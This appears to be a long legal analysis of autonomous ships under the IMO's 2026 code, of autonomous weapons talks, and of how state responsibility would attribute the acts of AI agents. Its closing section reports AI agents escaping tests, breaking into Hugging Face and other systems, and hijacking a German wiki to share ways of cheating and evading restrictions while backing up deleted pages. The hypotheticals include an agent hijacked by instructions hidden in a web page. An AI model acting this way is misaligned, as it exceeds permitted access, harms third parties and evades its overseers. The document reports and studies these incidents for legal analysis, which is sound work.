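In 2018 the IMO committees for safety, legal questions and port formalities each began reviewing how their treaties would apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). A working group wrote up the safety committee's review in May 2021 in IMO's *Regulatory Scoping Exercise for the Use of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (2021).

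The three committees gave their shared questions, above all the role of the master, to a joint group. In April 2023 this group agreed that every autonomous ship needs a human master, who may not have to be on board. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) covers the next meeting, in May 2024, where the group added that masters may delegate tasks but not their overriding responsibility. Fifty-five member states attended, including Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which run the world's largest ship registries. One delegation thought that the existing rules on a master's authority implied that the master is on board. The Legal Committee approved the group's report in March 2025, as IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025) records.

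Drafting the code took longer than planned. An earlier plan was to adopt it at a session in 2025, according to IACS (2026), the association of the societies that inspect and certify ships. In December 2024 the safety committee moved the date to May 2026, according to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*. The chapter on people was the last major one to be finished. The committee adopted the code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July.

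### Still a ship

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines its subject as "a ship which, to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". The definition treats these vessels as ships and sets no minimum number of people on board. The code excludes ordinary automation and covers a ship only if autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do. That work can be a single function, such as navigation, on a ship that still carries a crew.

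The code covers cargo ships under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main safety treaty, when the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for them. In practice these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage, though the IMO also invites governments to apply the code to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable. The code does not cover high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service.

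Autonomous ships stay in the same legal category as conventional ships because they keep the same obligations. They must follow the collision regulations and have no privilege over conventional ships. The flag state issues a special safety certificate in addition to the usual ones, and a document stating the minimum safe crew for the ship and for any remote operations centre from which people operate it. In 2025 MarineLink reported a decision that even uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress and must have a plan for doing so.

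### The master ashore

A human master is responsible for the ship at all times and must be able to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if crew or other people are. Several people may serve as master during a voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. An autonomous navigation system may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use the plan until the master approves it.

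In the code, an "agent" is any human or software that performs or supervises control actions. Software can therefore steer the ship and supervise other software, but it cannot be the master.

The legal scholar Shani Friedman, working from an advanced draft, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) that requiring human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship. The two conflict less than they appear to, because the adopted text calls a process autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", and a system can do that while a person remains able to override it. But Friedman is right that the code leaves little room for a ship that nobody supervises, since it requires the people responsible for a ship's operation to be ready at all times to take over its autonomous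 functions.

Remote operations centres in other countries raise a harder problem under article 94. A flag state must exercise effective control over its ships, but a ship's master may work in an office under another government's jurisdiction. One delegation told the joint group in 2024 that such a centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. The IMO's Legal Committee thought the flag state and the host state would need to make arrangements. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that, under the code, each flag state certifies the centre for the ships flying its flag. One office might therefore have to satisfy several governments. A certificate does not by itself give a flag state's officials the right to enter an office abroad.

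### The timetable

The next steps, according to IMO (2026), are:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Develop a framework for the trial phase, which the IMO calls the experience-building phase |
| 2028 | Start developing the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adopt the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | Mandatory code enters into force |

The IMO does not plan to start drafting the mandatory version until 2028, although some reports, such as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), said the code could become mandatory as early as that year.

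Even the official dates may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss the framework for the trial phase. The safety committee was due to return to it at its session of 14 to 18 December 2026, announced in IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so in early December governments still had no agreed form for reporting their experience. DNV notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory code without completing the trial phase, so evidence from the trial is less certain to shape the rules.

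The mandatory code would come into force through a new chapter of SOLAS. The treaty treats a party's silence about such an amendment as acceptance, so nobody will have to argue about whether it amounted to acquiescence. IMO set out the procedure when it adopted other SOLAS amendments in May. The parties are deemed to have accepted an amendment by a fixed date unless more than a third of them object, or objections come from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

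### What applying a voluntary code can prove

A flag state that certifies a crewless freighter with a master ashore is applying SOLAS and the Law of the Sea Convention as permitting such a ship. This could count as subsequent practice under article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, and the code's voluntary status does not rule that out. In its 2018 conclusions on treaty interpretation, the International Law Commission said that an agreement among the parties on a treaty's meaning need not be legally binding. But in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as such an agreement, because many had passed without the support of all the parties, and Japan was among those that had not supported them.

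The account of the code's adoption mentions no vote and no state that opposed it. The main difficulty is that the code hardly interprets the treaties. Its preamble says that autonomous ships must conform to the Law of the Sea Convention but does not explain how a master ashore satisfies article 94. It also says that SOLAS and other IMO rules do not fully address these ships. A government can follow the code as sound safety practice, or to fill a gap, without taking a view on what the existing treaties mean.

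One provision does come close to interpreting the watchkeeping rules. It allows a flag state to treat a remote operations centre as a location "directly associated" with the bridge, so that the rules can also apply to people ashore. This reading considerably stretches a phrase that covered the chartroom. One delegation said in May that governments had too little experience to decide the point and that the provision should not change existing mandatory requirements. The committee kept the provision, but its wording is only that a flag state "may" take this view, which shows at most that governments were willing to permit the reading. The delegation's reservation is a reason not to claim that all of them share it.

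The code is much better evidence that a cargo ship without a crew is still a ship. The delegations negotiated on that basis for years, and the objections in the IMO's reports concern the master, jobs, safety and jurisdiction, not whether the vessel is a ship. The way flag states apply the code also supports this. If a ship follows the code instead of an ordinary SOLAS requirement, the flag state records an exemption or an equivalent arrangement on the ship's SOLAS certificate, and only a ship that SOLAS covers needs an exemption from it. But the same exemption weakens any claim that a master ashore already satisfies the requirement.

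Even if it is not used to interpret existing rules, the code could gain legal force through article 94(5), which requires flag states to conform to "generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices". If most maritime states adopt the code's crewing rules, article 94 may oblige a flag state to follow them. Lawyers disagree about whether a non-binding standard can qualify, and in 2026 hardly any ships were operating under this one. The case would be far stronger for a mandatory code in force for most of the world's fleet.

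Coastal states have reason to watch this closely because article 21 of the Law of the Sea Convention bars them from imposing their own crewing rules on foreign ships in innocent passage, except to give effect to generally accepted international rules. Once those rules allow crewless ships, a coastal state can no longer exclude a ship just for having no crew. At the May session, one state, which the IMO's report does not name, reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. Its support for the code therefore cannot be read as consent to their free passage.

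Friedman adds that an autonomous ship's systems might gather information about the coast or interfere with communications, either of which could make its passage non-innocent. That concern also applies to a crewed ship with the same sensors. She also notes that the convention defines marine pollution as something people introduce, and asks whether a spill that an autonomous ship causes by itself would count. It probably would, because the definition includes pollution that people introduce indirectly, and people decide to send the ship to sea.

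### What the national trials show

Autonomous ships were sailing before the code existed, under what gCaptain describes as experimental approvals and individual flag-state arrangements. According to The Maritime Executive, the Chinese vessel *Zhi Fei* was the first to complete a fully autonomous container voyage. South Korea has national regulations to promote the development and commercial use of such ships. For the May session, Russia submitted an account of its experience with autonomous ships under its flag, and Japan reported on trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres.

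These approvals are state practice, and they support the view that the vessels are ships. They are weaker evidence that ships may sail without a crew. A government that grants an experimental approval may well believe that the ordinary rules still require a crew, and a trial with seafarers on board does not test whether they do. A trial in a state's own waters also does not require any other government to respond. In August 2026 CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) reported that Singapore's port authority would test autonomous and remote operations in port waters with Ocean Infinity. Singapore's agreement to those operations does not mean it accepts that foreign autonomous ships may enter without its agreement.

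### Why this suited cargo ships and not warships

Shipowners need other countries to accept their ships' certificates, because a freighter that only its flag state considers lawful is of little use in international trade. Ports and cargo owners also benefit from common standards. Governments therefore had a commercial reason to agree on rules before a serious dispute arose, whereas the navies that seized American drones had no comparable reason to settle the drones' status.

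Interest in common rules varied between countries. The Cook Islands asked how the IMO would secure a fair transition for seafarers whose jobs may disappear, particularly those from developing countries. Other delegations said that many developing countries lacked the expertise to oversee autonomous ships.

The IMO also gave governments somewhere to keep working on the subject, because it could pass questions between committees and postpone adoption when the text was not ready. ICAO had the same advantage when it decided that drones with remote pilots were "pilotless" aircraft. But the IMO left some of the hardest matters for later or for other bodies. One state wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible liability without proof of fault for the most autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. According to a draft submission published by the Council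 of the EU, governments left the working conditions of remote operators to the International Labour Organization.

Port inspections put further pressure on flag states. Officials can board a foreign merchant ship in port, check its certificates and detain it if it is unsafe, so a ship that its flag state approved leniently may be held at its first foreign port. Inspectors would need a way to do these checks on a ship with no crew aboard. In 2024 China proposed that governments work out how inspectors would get documents and system records from such a ship and its remote operations centre, and the joint group passed the proposal to the safety committee.

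None of this applies easily to warships, which do not need commercial certificates and are immune from inspection by foreign officials. Navies also have reasons to keep the capabilities of their uncrewed vessels secret, so they are unlikely to share data as the IMO's trial phase requires. The United States can cite the code as evidence that governments accept a responsible person ashore, which supports its argument about remote crews by analogy. But the code expressly excludes warships, so it is not evidence that those governments accept remote command of one.

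## Autonomous weapons and state-run AI agents, 2013 to 2026: whose act is it

The IMO keeps a human master in charge of every autonomous cargo ship, so a person always answers for the ship. A weapon that selects its own targets, or an AI agent that handles a government's purchasing, may do something that nobody in the government chose. If that action harms another country, the harmed country has to show that it was an act of the state.

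States have discussed this problem longest for weapons. They largely agree that an autonomous weapon is something humans use and that a state is responsible for the breaches it commits with one, but they still disagree about how to define such weapons and whether new rules are needed. Those talks do not cover AI agents unrelated to weapons, so for these lawyers have to work from the Articles on State Responsibility, which are based on the assumption that states act through people.

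### From expert meetings to an agreed text

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose five protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In November 2013 its parties agreed to hold these talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three expert meetings, from 2014 to 2016, after which the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group works by consensus.

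In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed that November. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under another principle, governments should not anthropomorphise the technology when making policy about it.

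The group's 2022 report affirmed that every internationally wrongful act of a state engages that state's responsibility, including acts that may involve autonomous weapons. After that, no government could easily argue that these weapons fall outside the ordinary law of state responsibility. But that statement covers only wrongful acts "of a state", and the group did not explain when something a weapon does counts as an act of the state.

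From 2024 the group drafted elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft, places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". States would have to keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should also limit the targets, duration and area of an operation, and ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

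The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) presented it as an agreement among all 128 parties to the CCW. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records governments' reactions. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the text requires control and human judgement and includes measures on responsibility. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced late changes and deletions. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, arguing that humanitarian law already applies in full.

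Russia's argument can be used as evidence against it, because a government that resists new rules on the ground that the existing ones are enough will find it hard to deny later that the existing ones apply.

Turkey was more guarded. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said shortly before the report's adoption that Turkey would join the consensus but did not accept that the text reflected "settled rules of customary international law". Turkey understood the word "must" in the text to describe obligations each state already had. The delegate asked for the statement to go on the record. Because of this statement, nobody can cite Turkey's consent as opinio juris for the whole text. But Turkey was protecting itself against new duties for states, and it did not suggest that a machine could have duties.

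### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments began the talks with very different definitions. In 2018 China proposed one that covered only weapons that humans could not stop once launched and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any real weapon would have qualified. The much broader 2026 definition, in paragraph 25 of the report, covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, while no human operator intervenes.

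In den Bosch recorded that the group understood this wording as a test of what a system can do, having considered and rejected proposals based on purpose or primary function. On this reading, a system is still autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it decides which objects in that category to attack. The case is different if the people planning the attack have themselves identified a particular formation as the target.

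The definition changed in the last week of bargaining. That August ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, had called the draft definition "workable and principled" and warned against weakening it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among the session documents a separate set of suggestions from the chair on paragraph 25 alone, dated 31 August, the day the session opened.

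*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, examines a change in how the adopted text describes a weapon's components. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station sending data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components operate together. In den Bosch told delegates that this meant the same thing. Sari doubts it, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a separate program may analyse the data and any of several weapons may fire. The components that make up the autonomous weapon can then change from one engagement to the next.

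Sari adds that equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need the legal review required for new weapons by article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war. By the same logic, an AI agent that sorts satellite images could count as part of a weapon while its output guides missiles, and as ordinary office software the rest of the time. The definition does not determine who is responsible, because a state answers for an unlawful missile strike whether or not the missile was autonomous.

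### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties had to decide in November whether to turn the agreed elements into a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed 2028 instead. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

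The conference overran into Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft text said delegates would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, the prohibitions and restrictions had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

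Under the outcome, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. The outcome reuses the verb "elaborate" from the group's earlier mandate. GGE on LAWS (2022) records that the parties told the group in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward", and an instrument is at least more definite than possible measures. Løvold thinks the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules.

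States disagreed about whether to make new law. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that humanitarian law was sufficient, while most participants thought the drafters of humanitarian law had not had automated targeting in mind. Neither Jurist nor Løvold reports any government arguing that a state escapes responsibility because the weapon chose the target, so the two sides seem to agree on that point.

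The delegations' agreement is good evidence for weapons but weaker evidence for other AI agents. They were discussing armed conflict, where a commander authorises each use of force and humanitarian law specifies the precautions commanders must take. They also assumed that the machine would stay within parameters set by people. The drafts are meant to prevent weapons from overriding their missions, but the delegations did not work out whose act it would be if one did.

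### The attribution rules and their human actor

Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Five of the articles on attribution bear on AI agents.

- Article 4 attributes the conduct of state organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces. An organ includes any person or entity that has this status under the state's own law.
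- Article 5 adds persons and entities that are not organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, for as long as they are acting in that capacity. A private company running a prison is a typical example.
- Article 7 makes the state responsible even if an organ or empowered entity exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, provided that it acts in its official capacity.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ required "effective control" of the operation in question.
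- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own. In 1980 the ICJ held that Iran had done this with the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran, once its leaders approved the seizure and decided to continue it.

Articles 7 and 8 treat disobedience differently. Under article 7, a state is responsible for a police officer who beats a prisoner against orders. Under article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to someone who is not one of its organs does not generally take on the risk that he will carry them out unlawfully, according to the International Law Commission's commentary. But the state is responsible if it had effective control of the operation. Whether a state is responsible for an AI agent that breaks its instructions could therefore depend on which article applies.

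A more basic difficulty is that, according to the Commission's commentary to article 2, an act of the state "must involve some action or omission by a human ...". If no human chose what an AI agent did, a government could argue that there was no act of the state.

That is a lot to read into one sentence. The Commission was explaining that a state is an abstraction and cannot act by itself, and in 2001 it only had to consider people acting for it. The sentence is also in the commentary, not in the articles, which refer in places to an "entity". Even so, courts rely heavily on the commentary, and the Commission explained "person or entity" as covering natural and legal persons, which ordinarily excludes software.

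### A break-in at a hospital

Suppose a health ministry uses an AI agent to buy medicines. Officials tell it to find out what hospitals abroad pay for a cancer drug and forbid it to enter any system without permission. The agent finds a leaked password online, logs into the network of a public hospital in a neighbouring country and copies the hospital's supply contracts. It also switches off a security program. This brings down the appointment system for two days, and doctors have to postpone operations. The ministry learns of this only when the neighbouring government complains.

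The neighbour has to prove a breach as well as attribution. Under the African Union's position on cyber operations, the login itself would be unlawful if the agent's act is the state's, while Britain would look for coercion and probably find none. This comparison of the theories of status assumes that bringing down the appointment system violated the neighbour's sovereignty.

### The agent as the ministry's tool

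Bérénice Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023) treats such systems as technology that a state's organs use. On this view, the machine has no conduct of its own in law, so there is none to attribute to anyone. The ministry is an organ under article 4 and was running the agent, so the ministry broke into the hospital. The decision to put the agent to work is the human action that the commentary requires.

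An AI agent that departs from its instructions is then like a missile that departs from its course. In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan. India blamed a technical malfunction, called the incident deeply regrettable and later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures. It did not deny that the flight was its act. This was not a legal admission, and a missile can go wrong in far fewer ways than an AI agent can, but India reacted as one would expect of a government that considers itself responsible for a malfunctioning machine.

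The ministry's best reply is that officials decided to compare prices, and nobody decided to enter the hospital's network. If the state's conduct ended with a lawful instruction, the neighbour would have to show that officials were careless, perhaps because they gave the agent unrestricted internet access or ignored earlier warnings, and that international law required more care of them.

Supporters of the tool theory can answer that an accident with state equipment is still state conduct, since the Articles do not generally require fault. That answer is persuasive for a breach of sovereignty but weaker for the ban on force, which may require intent. Boutin also discusses a state's responsibility for developing or buying a system without ensuring that the system can comply with the law. Under that approach, the ministry's purchase and testing records become evidence.

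### The agent as an organ or empowered entity

Magdalena Pacholska (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that existing weapons raise no special problem, because the commander who authorises their use links them to the state. She makes an exception for a future system that could change its own operating rules beyond a predetermined framework, and suggests it might be fairer to regard such a system as an agent of the state, akin to an organ. Samuli Haataja, who has written on autonomous cyber capabilities, also defends an approach based on state organs and empowered entities.

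The main advantage of treating the AI agent as an organ of the state is that article 7 then applies. Under that article, if a human buyer at the ministry had used the leaked password against orders, the state would be responsible, because he was doing his job with the ministry's equipment. The state would be responsible for the agent's break-in on the same basis, and the neighbour would no longer have to connect it to a human decision.

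Under Article 4, whether something is a state organ depends first on the state's own law, and governments have not been eager to give software official status. Albania went furthest. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, but the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and operating it, which is closer to treating it as a tool. Status in domestic law isn't conclusive, because the ICJ has accepted that a group can be equated with an organ if it depends completely on the state. An agent that runs on a ministry's servers with a ministry's passwords could hardly be more dependent, but the ICJ was speaking of people.

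Article 5 is a poor fit for the hospital case. Any private clinic buys medicine, so doing so may not involve governmental authority. Article 4 has no such limit, and the commentary says that an organ's commercial conduct also counts as an act of the state.

The organ theory also needs a way to tell official conduct from private conduct. A police officer who robs a shop on his day off does not act for the state, but software has no off-duty time on which to base that distinction. If an agent used the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, lawyers could treat everything it does as official, which would make the state's responsibility nearly unlimited, or they could devise a new test based on its assigned tasks. Lawyers who describe an AI system as if it were an official also come close to the anthropomorphism that the 2019 principles warned against.

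### The agent as a legal person

International law already has legal persons that are not states. In 1949 the ICJ held that the UN could bring claims in its own name, and said that the subjects of a legal system need not all have the same nature or rights. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they cause. The proposal concerned civil law within the EU and drew strong opposition from AI researchers and lawyers.

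If the procurement agent were an international legal person with its own obligations, the neighbour could accuse the agent itself of the break-in. The accusation would achieve little unless the agent had money to pay compensation and somebody could take the agent to court. The neighbour would still want to hold the state responsible, and would need to attribute the agent's conduct to the state under the same articles as before.

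If other states recognised its agent as an international person, the ministry would have a new defence. States are not generally responsible for the acts of a separate international person merely because they helped to create it, and the government could argue that the same applies to its agent. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, calls both international and domestic personhood for state agents superfluous and potentially counterproductive. It is right about international personhood, but domestic personhood might help a victim, because the agent would then be a legal person of the sort that articles 4 and 5 cover.

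### Liability without a wrongful act

A treaty could also make a state pay for the damage its AI agents cause, whether or not anyone broke the law. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 does this for satellites by making a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground. After the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars. The Soviet Union paid three million in a 1981 settlement, without admitting liability.

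In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed making states liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons even if nobody acted wilfully. She reasoned that such a weapon could do something that would be a war crime if a person did it, yet leave no one a court could convict. Under a similar treaty for AI agents, the neighbour could recover the cost of restoring the appointment system by proving only that the ministry ran the agent and that the agent caused the damage. It would not have to argue about sovereignty.

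No such treaty exists, so the neighbour gets nothing under this theory today. A treaty's coverage would also depend on how the parties defined damage. The Space Liability Convention covers injury and damage to property, and under the same definition the hospital might get nothing for its copied contracts. Some governments might come to treat compensation as the price of using careless agents. If states announced that AI agents needed a special regime and then failed to agree on one, a government could also cite the attempt as proof that the ordinary rules do not apply.

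### When the facts change

For the original break-in, the tool and organ theories both make the ministry's state responsible for violating sovereignty. They differ when the facts change.

| Change in the facts | Tool | Organ | Legal person | Special liability treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider takes over the agent with instructions hidden in a web page | State probably responsible only for poor security, if it had a duty to do better | State arguably still responsible for the break-in | Agent perhaps responsible; state only for poor security | State pays, unless the treaty exempts sabotage |
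| The agent copies the contracts and disrupts nothing | State responsible if copying alone is a breach | Same | Agent responsible if the rule binds it | Probably no payment |
| Officials learn of the break-in, approve it and keep the agent connected | State also responsible for what its officials did | Same | State may have adopted the agent's act under article 11 | Payment covers any further damage |

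The first row is the hardest. If the agent is a tool, it is like a stolen car, and the crash is not the owner's act. On the organ theory it is more like a corrupt official, and under the Commission's commentary, article 7 covers taking a bribe to perform an official act. The bribery comparison is strained, because an official who takes a bribe knows what he is doing. But a victim will prefer it, because it is difficult to prove that a foreign ministry secured its software badly.

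### How practice could favour one reading

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. It argues that such agents could be useful even if their legal status remained unclear, but that the scheme would work better if states clarified it, either generally or in particular treaties. Its preferred solution is to attribute the agents' actions to the state that deploys them, under an "evolutive" reading of the Articles on State Responsibility, one that develops with circumstances.

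Loopholes are a particular concern in the article. A state might order its agents to exploit gaps in a treaty, or the agents might find the gaps without an order. Leaving attribution open would create a further gap, because a government could promise not to break into foreign networks, give its agents instructions that comply with the promise and still benefit when they break in. Its officials would have ordered nothing unlawful, and the agent's acts would not count as the state's. Any theory that attributes those acts to the state closes this gap. The special liability treaty closes it only in part, because a state willing to pay compensation could still let its agents break in.

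Evidence about an agent's reasoning may not help much. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that an agent asked to judge whether an action is lawful may assume unlikely facts that suit its principal, and that the written reasoning of AI models can contain misleading rationalisations. If the ministry's logs show that the agent concluded the leaked password amounted to permission, that may be how it reached its decision, or it may be a justification that had little to do with it. A rule that made responsibility depend on what the agent believed would often be impossible to apply, which is another reason to prefer the tool theory for any obligation that does not require intent.

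The Articles are not a treaty, so states would have to accept an evolutive reading of them as custom, by applying it to their own agents and demanding that others do the same. The weapons talks are the largest body of practice so far, and they support the tool theory, because governments have consistently described machines as things for which people and states are responsible. The talks give almost no support to legal personality.

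Incidents would add more specific evidence, depending on how governments explain them. If the ministry told its neighbour that a system it operates had malfunctioned and offered to repair the damage, it would be treating the agent as a tool. If it said the agent had exceeded its authority, that would suggest it regarded the agent as a state organ. If it offered money without discussing the law, as the Soviet Union did over Cosmos 954, the question would remain open. The ministry might instead say that the agent had acted on its own and that the state was not involved. The neighbour would then have good reason to protest in legal terms, because if other governments did not object to that defence, every state with an AI agent could use it.

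## AI agent intrusions, 2025 to 2026: what governments said and did

The AI agents that broke into third parties' computers during tests in 2026 belonged to American companies rather than a government. Governments questioned the companies and one U.S. state sued, but no government is publicly known to have accused another country of breaching international law.

### The incidents

| Incident | Who ran the agent | Who was affected | Official reaction |
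|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign reported in November 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | About 30 organisations around the world | China said it opposes hacking; no known legal claim by a victim's government |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, during a test | An American company with French founders | No known claim between states; California sued OpenAI |
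| Takeover of a wiki, from May 2026 | OpenAI | A German website | The European Commission looked into it under EU law |
| Break-ins disclosed from July to September 2026 | Anthropic, Meta and Google, during tests | Several outside organisations | The Commission held talks with Anthropic; no known claim between states |

The 2025 campaign is the only one that may have been the work of a state. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent against technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If that is right, the agent was a hacking tool, and the legal question is the familiar one of whether the hackers were acting for China. But the accusation came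 from a company, and China took no position on AI agents in its general statement about hacking.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced a break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test of their hacking ability and searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the models reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials.

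HSF Kramer describes Hugging Face as based in the United States, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) places the attack there too. RTL's *Quand l'IA se rebelle* (2026), however, described the incident as an American AI hacking a French start-up. If the company and the attack were both in the United States, one American company's agents broke into another American company, and the founders' French nationality gave France no claim. OpenAI found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, which it did not name.

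The wiki incident crossed a border more clearly. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reported that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents used it to swap advice on cheating at tasks and evading restrictions, and they made backups when the moderator began deleting their pages. Anyone may edit the wiki, so it is unclear whether the agents broke into anything. A researcher at King's College London considered their efforts to tamper with the site a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed.

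Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests, and by September it had reported a fourth case. Meta and Google made similar disclosures. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic's and Meta's agents had internet access by mistake.

### What governments said

None of the companies' accidents is state practice. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and there is no sign that the government instructed it to run the test or controlled how it was run. If a government institute had been testing the model, its conduct would count as the state's. A government's response to a private accident can be state practice. If Germany had told the United States that the agents' edits violated German sovereignty, it would have made a legal claim that other states could support or reject.

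Germany is not known to have said anything of the kind, though its government has commented on policy and risk. On 30 July its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the OpenAI breach showed the need for stronger safeguards and greater European self-sufficiency in AI, according to Reuters' *German minister urges faster AI self-sufficiency after OpenAI test breach*. OECD's *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises a warning from German security agencies that advanced models make cyberattacks easier to automate.

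The European Commission, the EU's executive, came closer to legal action, but under EU law and against the companies. Its officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but did not say when. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes the spokesman Thomas Regnier warning that such reports are "not just a tick-box". He also said that the EU had seen "many losses of control recently", according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

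The Commission was acting under the EU's AI Act, which has let it fine providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was also adding 38 people to the office that monitors them. This is evidence that the EU considers itself entitled to regulate a foreign company whose agents cause trouble in Europe, but it is not evidence of whether the company's home state has done anything wrong.

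OpenAI made its disclosure on the second day of the first substantive session of the UN's new cyber mechanism. The subject would have suited the agenda, which according to NAMIB included threats and legal questions. EEAS (2026), the EU's statement on threats at that session, calls a common understanding of the threat landscape the starting point for the talks. But delegates usually read texts that their capitals have cleared, and two or three days is very little time to form a legal view of a new kind of incident. The General Assembly's committee on international security offered another opportunity that autumn, but a government can discuss AI risks there without accusing anyone of a breach.

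### Can the silence mean anything?

Governments could have reacted, since the incidents were reported worldwide. Not knowing about the wiki could excuse their silence about it only until September, when the story became public.

But governments had little reason to protest. No state had claimed that its companies' agents may enter foreign computers, so other states had no such claim to accept. Most governments had suffered no injury of their own from the Hugging Face break-in. Germany had more reason to react to the wiki incident, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. By early December, less than five months had passed since OpenAI's first disclosure, so governments had also had little time to react.

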